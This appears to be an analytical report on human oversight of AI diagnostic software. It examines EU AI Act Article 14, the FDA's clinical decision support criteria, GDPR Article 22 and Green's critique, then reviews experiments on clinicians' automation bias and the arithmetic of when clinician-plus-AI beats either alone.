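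Serious errors may also be rare. In LungIMPACT, expert reviewers recommended a CT scan for suspected cancer on about one X-ray in 140, after the AI and the report disagreed. If serious problems were equally rare in this queue, the clinician would probably see at most one in the hour.

The queue does badly on the other account too. An unchanged shadow on an old X-ray would be a reason for a different report, but nobody in the arrangement is likely to see it, so tracking fails. As for tracing, the signature leads to the clinician, while the person who best understands the risk may be the manager who set the pace. (Who is legally liable is a separate question.)

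### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most of the article's requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026.

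**Paragraph 1** requires the system, including its user interface, to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A product that gave only a result, with no way to inspect the image, would probably not meet this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so it is meant to supplement a sound product.

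Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

**Paragraph 4** has the most practical detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

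- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

**Paragraph 5** applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. EU lawmakers did not require a second independent check for diagnosis.

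Points (d) and (e) correspond to causal power, and points (a) and (c) to epistemic access. Automation bias is partly a matter of self-control. The article doesn't address the overseer's intentions or mention time. Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time per case, but the Act leaves that to interpretation.

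The clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for people to act on, which describes nearly all AI diagnostic support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the clause only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. They question whether the Act should instead regulate the bias itself, since the way a hospital organises work can cause it and the provider controls only part of that. They also want the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

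Their criticism is convincing. A provider might try to satisfy point (b) with a page in the manual and a short training video. The clinician with 120 reports could remember the whole video and still not have time to open the earlier scan.

Enforcement will be difficult for a related reason. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when an overseer recognises automation bias, or when someone understands a system's limits well enough.

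### When Article 14 applies to medical devices

Article 14 does not yet apply to AI medical devices. It is now due to apply from 2 August 2028, but a proposal before the European Parliament could change this again before then.

An AI medical device is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of such products, including diagnostic imaging software. (IVDs, or in vitro diagnostics, test samples such as blood.) A narrow group of low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside this category.

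The original start date for these devices was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Industry associations lobbied for medical devices to be subject only to medical device rules, and the Parliament proposed moving the devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. In the final compromise, lawmakers rejected that move for medical devices but accepted it for machinery.

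The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start for medical devices by a year. It lets the Commission switch off some AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equivalent protection. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", but this probably makes little difference to diagnostic software, which is usually a medical device in its own right.

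A few systems used in health care are high-risk because the Act separately lists certain sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Article 14 applies to those uses from 2 December 2027.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy software in 2029 that was not designed to satisfy Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and these may include some software for public hospitals.

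The European Commission's pending *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025) would amend the two medical device regulations and the list that ties them to the AI Act. Taylor Wessing expects the device rules to become the main framework under this plan, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

The Parliament's public health committee voted on the plan on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but its point about exemptions is fair. If the plan becomes law, Article 14 may reach diagnostic software only indirectly, or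 hardly at all.

### The American test for software that escapes device regulation

The EU requires human oversight of risky products, while in the United States, a clinician's ability to review software's recommendations can be a reason not to regulate it as a medical device.

Congress created this exemption in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current text, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, replaced a version from 6 January. It is final but non-binding guidance. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

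1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and is not meant to replace or direct their judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it for a decision about a patient.

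The criterion on images alone excludes most AI diagnostic support. The X-ray software in LungIMPACT would be a device in the United States no matter how well its results were explained. The test matters mainly for risk scores based on health records and for LLMs that work from a written description of the patient.

A single function can change how the FDA treats a product. Software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the clinician reviews and finalises it. If the software also analyses the image, it is a device. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary record data can also stay outside the FDA's focus, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

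In the guidance, the FDA also recommends that developers tell reviewers the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should list the inputs and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and results for clinicians to judge whether it suits their own patients. For each case, the output should point out anything missing or unexpected, such as an absent blood result. Developers may use other methods that also make independent review possible.

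The FDA's approach is more concrete than Article 14 about what the professional must be able to know. The agency won't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision allows independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for it. A sepsis alert would very likely count as time-critical. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, which it says takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

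The border is still vague because the FDA hasn't defined "time critical". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved the limit on urgent decisions from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, without changing its overall approach.

A larger gap is that the test covers what the software is intended to make possible, not whether clinicians in a given hospital actually review its recommendations. A tool for planning routine care could meet every criterion and explain its data and methods very well. A clinic could still give its doctors only 30 seconds per recommendation because they are busy, even though the decisions are not medically urgent.

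### Solely automated decisions under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

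The rule is stricter for health data. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on this data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. A hospital that let software clear X-rays with no human reader would probably need one of these justifications, since a false all-clear can delay treatment for months. A flag that moves a patient's X-ray up the reading queue by a few hours is less likely to count as a significant decision.

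Much in Article 22 depends on the word "solely", as it does in the WHO's list of forbidden uses. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines on the article that an organisation can't avoid the rule through token human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. By that standard, the clinician with the queue may not count as human involvement, and his hospital could be making solely automated decisions even though he signs each one.

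The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A medical risk score might also count as an automated decision if doctors nearly always follow it. But it is uncertain how far the court's reasoning extends from credit to medicine, where a doctor usually has other evidence.

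In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations preparing for the AI Act take cues from the GDPR. The two laws complement each other, because Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what providers must build and patients can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR when nobody really reviewed a decision. The GDPR may also change, as a separate package of amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

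### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person with the right tools and authority will catch the machine's errors. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others require that a human keep discretion over the final decision. A third group requires the human input to be meaningful.

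According to Green, the evidence suggests that people often cannot do the oversight these policies assign to them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. Green also argues that, by treating oversight as what makes an algorithm acceptable, the policies allow governments to adopt flawed tools that might otherwise have met more resistance. Having a human reviewer then creates a false sense of security and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame when things go wrong.

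Green was writing about government, including courts and welfare offices, but the objection also applies to the American exemption. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms can avoid the FDA's review of devices because a doctor is supposed to be able to check its reasoning. If doctors can't do that reliably, the exemption removes one safeguard by relying on another that doesn't work. The objection applies less strongly to the AI Act, which requires oversight in addition to accuracy, data quality and risk management.

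Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which moves the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. In the first of two stages, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify using one at all and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. In the second, the public reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if it gets approval.

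A hospital version of Green's approach would require more than most hospitals do now. The shadow-mode run in Greater Manchester tested how well the software found cancers, but not whether radiologists would notice when it was wrong. Green would want that tested too.

### Replies to Green

Clinicians may be better able to oversee AI than many of the officials Green had in mind. A radiologist has years of training in the task, can inspect the same image as the software and can order another test. LungIMPACT offers some support for this, since most of the disagreements that experts reviewed needed no action. The human readers evidently filtered out many unhelpful AI findings, but this did not protect every patient, since some cancers in the trial were still missed.

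Another reply is that poor oversight often reflects poor conditions, which a hospital can change. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, the clinician with the queue lacks information and time, so telling him to be more vigilant would not help. This answers Green in principle, but if a doctor needs several minutes and the earlier scans to check each AI draft, the software saves much less labour than it was supposed to.

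Like the WHO's human warranty, institutional review also has the weakness that it works with groups of patients. A committee can't notice that the shadow on one woman's X-ray was there in 2021, because someone has to look at her scans to see that. Institutional approval therefore can't fully replace a clinician's judgement in individual cases. Green's proposal allows for a clinician in this role if there is evidence that having one helps.

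Democratic approval is the hardest part of Green's proposal to apply to medicine. A city council can reasonably debate whether the police should use an algorithm, but a public vote on every medical AI tool would be impractical, and delay can harm patients. A regulator is the nearest practical substitute. It could require evidence of how clinicians and the software perform together before accepting human review as a safeguard, which would meet most of Green's demand without a vote. Neither Article 14 nor the American test clearly requires that evidence today.

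## How automation bias leads clinicians to accept wrong advice

Researchers have studied what clinicians do when the software is wrong, mostly in small experiments, and much of this work concerns automation bias. The idea comes from aviation research. Autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent and relied on imperfect guidance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, credits the psychologists Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept.

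Automation bias can lead to a commission error, as when a radiologist reports an old scar as a possible tumour because the AI marked it. It can also lead to an omission error, as when the radiologist misses a tumour that the AI did not mark. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, since a false mark at least gives the radiologist something to inspect.

A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI output might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not necessarily show automation bias. A study can distinguish automation bias from the clinician's own error only if it records what the clinician thought without the AI.

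### From wrong advice to a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small tumour partly behind a rib, and the software returns "no findings". The radiologist can miss the tumour in the following way:

1. The advice arrives before the radiologist has formed a view.
2. The radiologist pays less attention to other evidence, such as a faint shadow or the patient's weight loss.
3. "No findings" anchors the judgement. It becomes the starting point, and the shadow now has to look quite striking to change the radiologist's mind.
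4. The radiologist stops checking early and never opens the previous X-ray, which would have shown that the shadow is new.

An eye-tracking study of breast screening offers direct evidence of the fall in attention. Ten NHS readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also fixated less often and for less time when the AI had wrongly cleared a case. These were omission errors, and the eye movements suggest that the readers searched less thoroughly. But the study was small and deliberately included an unusually high share of AI errors, so the 32-point drop is not an estimate for ordinary screening.

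In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model for both, with attention at its centre. On their account, a radiologist can miss a tumour because their attention was elsewhere, even if they never decided to trust the software.

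Anchoring affects how people weigh evidence they have noticed. A pathologist who would have estimated 40% tumour cells in a sample might reject an AI's figure of 80% but still write 55% after seeing it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment that provides some evidence of this effect with diagnostic advice. People who saw the AI recommendation first tended to defer to it more, especially physicians who saw an LLM's explanation first.

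A supervisor could most easily observe the last step. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it, perhaps because they feel that responsibility has passed to the machine. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. Mistakes in these cases are harder to catch because a patient with a normal result often has no further tests that could expose them.

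These steps can overlap, and an experiment that records only the final diagnosis can't show which of them went wrong.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). So part of what researchers call automation bias may be how clinicians ordinarily take advice when they are unsure. Software makes the problem larger because one faulty program can advise thousands of clinicians at once.

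### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields on how often the bias occurs and what affects it. They noted that clinical decision support improves overall performance in most studies, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Later work has added detail on several influences, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

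**Workload.** Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The 2019 paper on clinical safety also identifies the end of a shift as a risky time. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that its effect depends on the task. Time pressure is different from distraction, and a radiologist who answers the phone while reading scans may be at more risk than one who reads quickly without interruption.

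People's trust in a tool depends partly on their own experience with it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research suggesting that people are less likely to question a system once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time. Most marketed diagnostic software would easily meet that threshold. Improving a tool can therefore make oversight harder, because it gives users more reason to stop checking the tool's advice.

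*Stuck on Suggestions* cites 1992 work by Lee and Moray, who found that people tend to go along with a system when they trust it more than their own judgement. Clinicians who are confident in their judgement are therefore harder to mislead, but this helps only if their confidence is justified.

Junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong AI output more often, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty), in which the more senior residents had about a tenth of the juniors' odds of showing automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). An estimate that large from so few people is unlikely to be exact, and the residents judged written cases instead of real images.

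People defer to an AI output more readily when it is harder to confirm independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The task was not medical, but a clinician who has to open a separate system to see an earlier scan faces the same kind of extra effort.

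Automation bias may be a particular risk with LLMs because their diagnoses are hard to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at the marked region, but Sánchez points out that checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this hypothesis directly.

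### Mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting breast images, and a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer.

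The researchers simulated an AI system and chose the category it suggested to the radiologists for every mammogram. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
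|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so an audit of only those cases would have missed the difference between them. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the category, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

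Reading the table as a comparison between working with and without AI exaggerates the harm. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the experiment did not measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. Some of the gap must come from correct suggestions that helped radiologists who would otherwise have chosen the wrong category.

That help could be considerable, because BI-RADS categories are hard to match exactly. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* that radiology residents working without AI agreed with the experts' category in 46.6% of readings. If the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment would have been right about half the time without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points rather than 60. This is a rough guess,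 since the two studies used different readers and images.

However, helpful suggestions probably did not produce the whole gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below it.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

The WHO recommends teaching clinicians how to avoid automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in 2026, reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues of physicians who already had some relevant training. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

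All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

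Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice, compared with 90.5% with unchanged advice.

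The effect of each piece of wrong advice was probably larger than 14 points, because the average includes three cases with sound recommendations. If all the harm came from the three flawed cases, the loss on each was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

The trial shows that physicians can complete a 20-hour course on LLMs, including their limits and how to evaluate their output, and still follow bad advice that they are free to ignore. This is a problem for any policy that relies on awareness, including the EU AI Act's clause on remaining aware of automation bias.

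But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have prevented about half the harm. Nor does the trial prove that training in general does not work. A course that spent most of its time on finding errors in realistic cases, for instance, might have a different effect.

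The study also had no group without AI. It compared good recommendations with flawed ones, so it doesn't show that physicians did worse with the flawed ones than they would have with their usual reference sources.

### Pathologists with an AI that was rarely wrong

A much larger trial of lung pathology had more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with an AI model's prediction on the screen and once without, in random order and four weeks apart. They were right in 91.7% of the 5,264 readings with AI and 83.2% of the 5,264 without it.

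The AI prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%. Since every pathologist read every case, these probably came from just 15 cases. The pathologists' final diagnoses in the 120 readings were as follows:

| Final diagnosis with the wrong AI prediction | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same error as the AI, but correct without AI | 12 |
| Same error as the AI, and also wrong without AI | 81 |
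| A different error | 1 |

The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 readings (77.5%), but automation bias may not explain most of these matches, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Two of the four tasks also offered only two answers, such as benign or malignant, so when the AI was wrong, any pathologist who was also wrong necessarily gave the same answer.

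In 12 readings, or 0.2% of all the AI-assisted readings, a pathologist was right alone but wrong with the AI. These readings are the clearest evidence of harm. In 477 other readings, the pathologist was wrong alone but right with the AI.

The same 12 readings make up a larger share of the occasions on which a pathologist could have corrected the AI. According to the table, a pathologist was right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings. So when the AI was wrong and the pathologist would have been right alone, the pathologist ended up with the AI's error at least 30% of the time. Researchers call the share of right answers that people keep in this situation relative self-reliance. The 30% estimate is uncertain because it is based on so few cases, and because pathologists sometimes change their diagnosis between two readings even without AI.

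The trial therefore doesn't show that pathologists were good at catching the AI's errors. The AI did little harm mainly because it made few errors, and most of those came in cases that the pathologists also found difficult. In the 81 shared errors, the AI may not have changed the diagnosis, but its agreement could have made pathologists less likely to ask a colleague.

### Why the rate of planted errors matters

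The three studies differ greatly in how often the advice was wrong.

| Study | Share of wrong advice | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the last 40 mammograms | Chosen by the researchers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% of cases in one group | Planted in ChatGPT's recommendations |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of AI-assisted readings | Made by the AI model itself |

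Researchers plant errors because an accurate AI makes too few to study in a small experiment. If the AI is wrong 2.3% of the time, a radiologist who reads 40 mammograms will probably see one error or none. Planting 12 errors makes it possible to measure how people respond to them, but it also makes the average result much worse than it would be with a more accurate tool.

In the mammography experiment, for example, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, their average accuracy would be 61.7%. If only 2.3% of the suggestions were wrong, it would be 78.3%, even with the radiologists just as susceptible to each wrong suggestion.

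An experiment with planted errors can estimate how likely clinicians are to follow wrong advice under the conditions tested. To work out how many patients this would harm, a hospital also needs to know how often its own tool is wrong, and in which cases.

Even the estimate for a single wrong suggestion may not carry over to practice, because people adjust to the tool they use. Participants who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious and check more carefully. A clinician who has used a reliable tool for two years has less reason to check, and research on complacency suggests they would miss more of the errors that do occur. The experiments could therefore overestimate the total harm while underestimating the chance that a clinician accepts any particular error. But participants may check less than they would at work, because they know no patient will suffer if they are wrong.

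The harm from wrong advice also depends on which cases the tool gets wrong. Errors planted in cases that clinicians would normally get right can change many correct answers. The lung pathology model tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also got wrong, so there were fewer correct answers to change. This pattern may not hold in every hospital, because a tool used with an unfamiliar scanner or a new group of patients could start making mistakes in cases that are easy for people.

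Evidence from ordinary practice would avoid some of these problems, but there is less of it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. Clinicians evidently rejected most of the wrong readings, so they did better than the radiologists who were given planted errors.

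### The reasons readers give for changing their minds

Most of these studies infer automation bias from the answers people give. Cîrlig and colleagues also asked people why they changed their answers. Ten radiology residents, each with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, assessed 223 breasts without AI and then again four weeks later with an AI result. The second time, they could also see their own earlier answers. Whenever they changed a BI-RADS category or their confidence in it, they chose a reason from three options.

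| Reason | Changes of category (216) | Changes of confidence only (325) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in the AI over the initial judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

When the AI points to a spot and the resident looks again and sees a finding they had overlooked, the AI is doing what a second reader is supposed to do. Changing a category out of trust in the AI is closer to automation bias but doesn't prove it, because it can be sensible for a beginner to defer to an accurate tool. Of the residents' category changes, 60.6% moved closer to the experts' category and 37.0% moved further away. The published figures don't show whether changes based on trust turned out worse than changes based on an overlooked finding.

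The residents' trust may have been partly misplaced, because the AI analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. Residents who deferred to the AI were therefore sometimes accepting advice based on less imaging than they had themselves.

Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy. Average confidence went from 3.95 to 4.16 on a five-point scale, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Most residents who became more or less confident without changing their answer attributed the shift to trust in the AI. Increased confidence can be harmful if the original answer was wrong, because a resident who feels sure has less reason to ask a senior colleague.

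The residents were also much more likely to change their answer when they had been unsure of it. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings they had rated 2 for confidence, but in only 3.6% of those they had rated 5. Good advice can help most when a resident is unsure, but that is also when the resident is least able to recognise bad advice.

The study has no comparison group that reread the images without AI. Some residents would probably have changed their answers anyway after four more weeks of training and a second look. The residents also reported their own reasons, and people don't always know what influenced them. A resident who notices a shadow only after the AI marks it may sincerely report having overlooked a finding, even if the shadow is harmless and the resident would have judged it so without the mark.

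## When a clinician with AI is more accurate than either alone

Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice measure how much bad advice lowers clinicians' accuracy. To judge whether its clinicians do better with the software than without it, or better than the software alone, a hospital also needs to know how much good advice raises their accuracy.

Comparing a clinician's diagnosis with an AI tool's can only improve accuracy if the two make different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, humans and AI make systematically different errors, and groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses. A single doctor with a single program has a harder task, because the doctor has only two answers to compare and has to work out which one is right.

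### The arithmetic of taking advice

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures of how well people do this, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Both measures require the clinician to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician changes to the AI's answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR), as in the lung pathology trial, is the share of right first answers that the clinician keeps when the AI is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that both would ideally equal 1, or 100%.

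To see how these rates affect accuracy, sort all the cases into four groups:

- B, the cases both get right
- W, the cases where only the AI is right
- R, the cases where only the clinician is right
- the cases both get wrong

Working alone, the clinician gets B + R cases right and the AI gets B + W. Now suppose the clinician sees the AI's answer, never abandons a right answer that the AI shares, and never finds the right answer when both were wrong. The number of right answers is then:

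B + RAIR × W + RSR × R

Compared with working alone, the clinician gains RAIR × W correct diagnoses by accepting good advice and loses (1 − RSR) × R by accepting bad advice. So the pair is more accurate than the clinician alone when RAIR × W is greater than (1 − RSR) × R.

Compared with the AI alone, the clinician gets RSR × R more cases right by overruling the AI's mistakes, but gets (1 − RAIR) × W cases wrong by rejecting correct advice. The pair is more accurate than the AI when RSR × R is greater than (1 − RAIR) × W.

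If the clinician and the AI are equally accurate, W equals R, and both conditions require RAIR and RSR to add up to more than 100%. A clinician who tosses a coin in every disagreement scores 50% on each, and one who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, so both total exactly 100%. A higher total means that the clinician can, to some extent, tell good advice from bad.

When either the clinician or the AI is much more accurate than the other, some ability to tell good advice from bad is not enough for the pair to outperform the better one alone. Suppose the AI is right in nine out of ten disagreements. Even a clinician who only occasionally rejects its advice will reject more good advice than bad, unless they are very good at spotting its errors.

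### Dermatologists answering exam questions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published the counts needed to try this out. They recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions like those in medical exams, for a total of 736 decisions.

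For each question, the physician first chose an answer without AI. The screen then showed the answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published totals allow the decisions to be divided as follows:

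| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (B) | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right (W) | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right (R) | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

RAIR was therefore 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The formula predicts 614 right answers, six more than the physicians gave. The difference comes from the first row, where physicians abandoned six right answers even though CORA had given the same answers, perhaps through second thoughts or a slip.

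Physicians were clearly more accurate with CORA than alone, correcting 110 answers and changing 23 from right to wrong. But the counts imply that CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or about 87.5%. The paper does not report this figure, which is derived from its table, but Chanda and colleagues do say that the assisted physicians did not exceed CORA's own accuracy. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but rejected 61 of its right ones.

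To close this gap, the physicians would have had to accept more of the AI's good advice, so telling them to be more suspicious of it would not have been enough. If they had rejected all the wrong advice and changed nothing else, they would have got 17 more answers right and still scored below CORA. If they had always judged correctly whether to trust the AI or themselves, they could have reached 692 right answers, or 94.0%, which is better than either achieved alone.

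The result depends heavily on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician. By the formula, with the same RAIR and RSR, a pair is more accurate than both partners only if W is between about 0.55 and 1.8 times R. Here W was 3.6 times R. A weak tool can make a clinician less accurate, while a clinician using a very strong one is likely to improve but still do worse than the tool. The second situation becomes more likely as models improve. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, the same system answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly.

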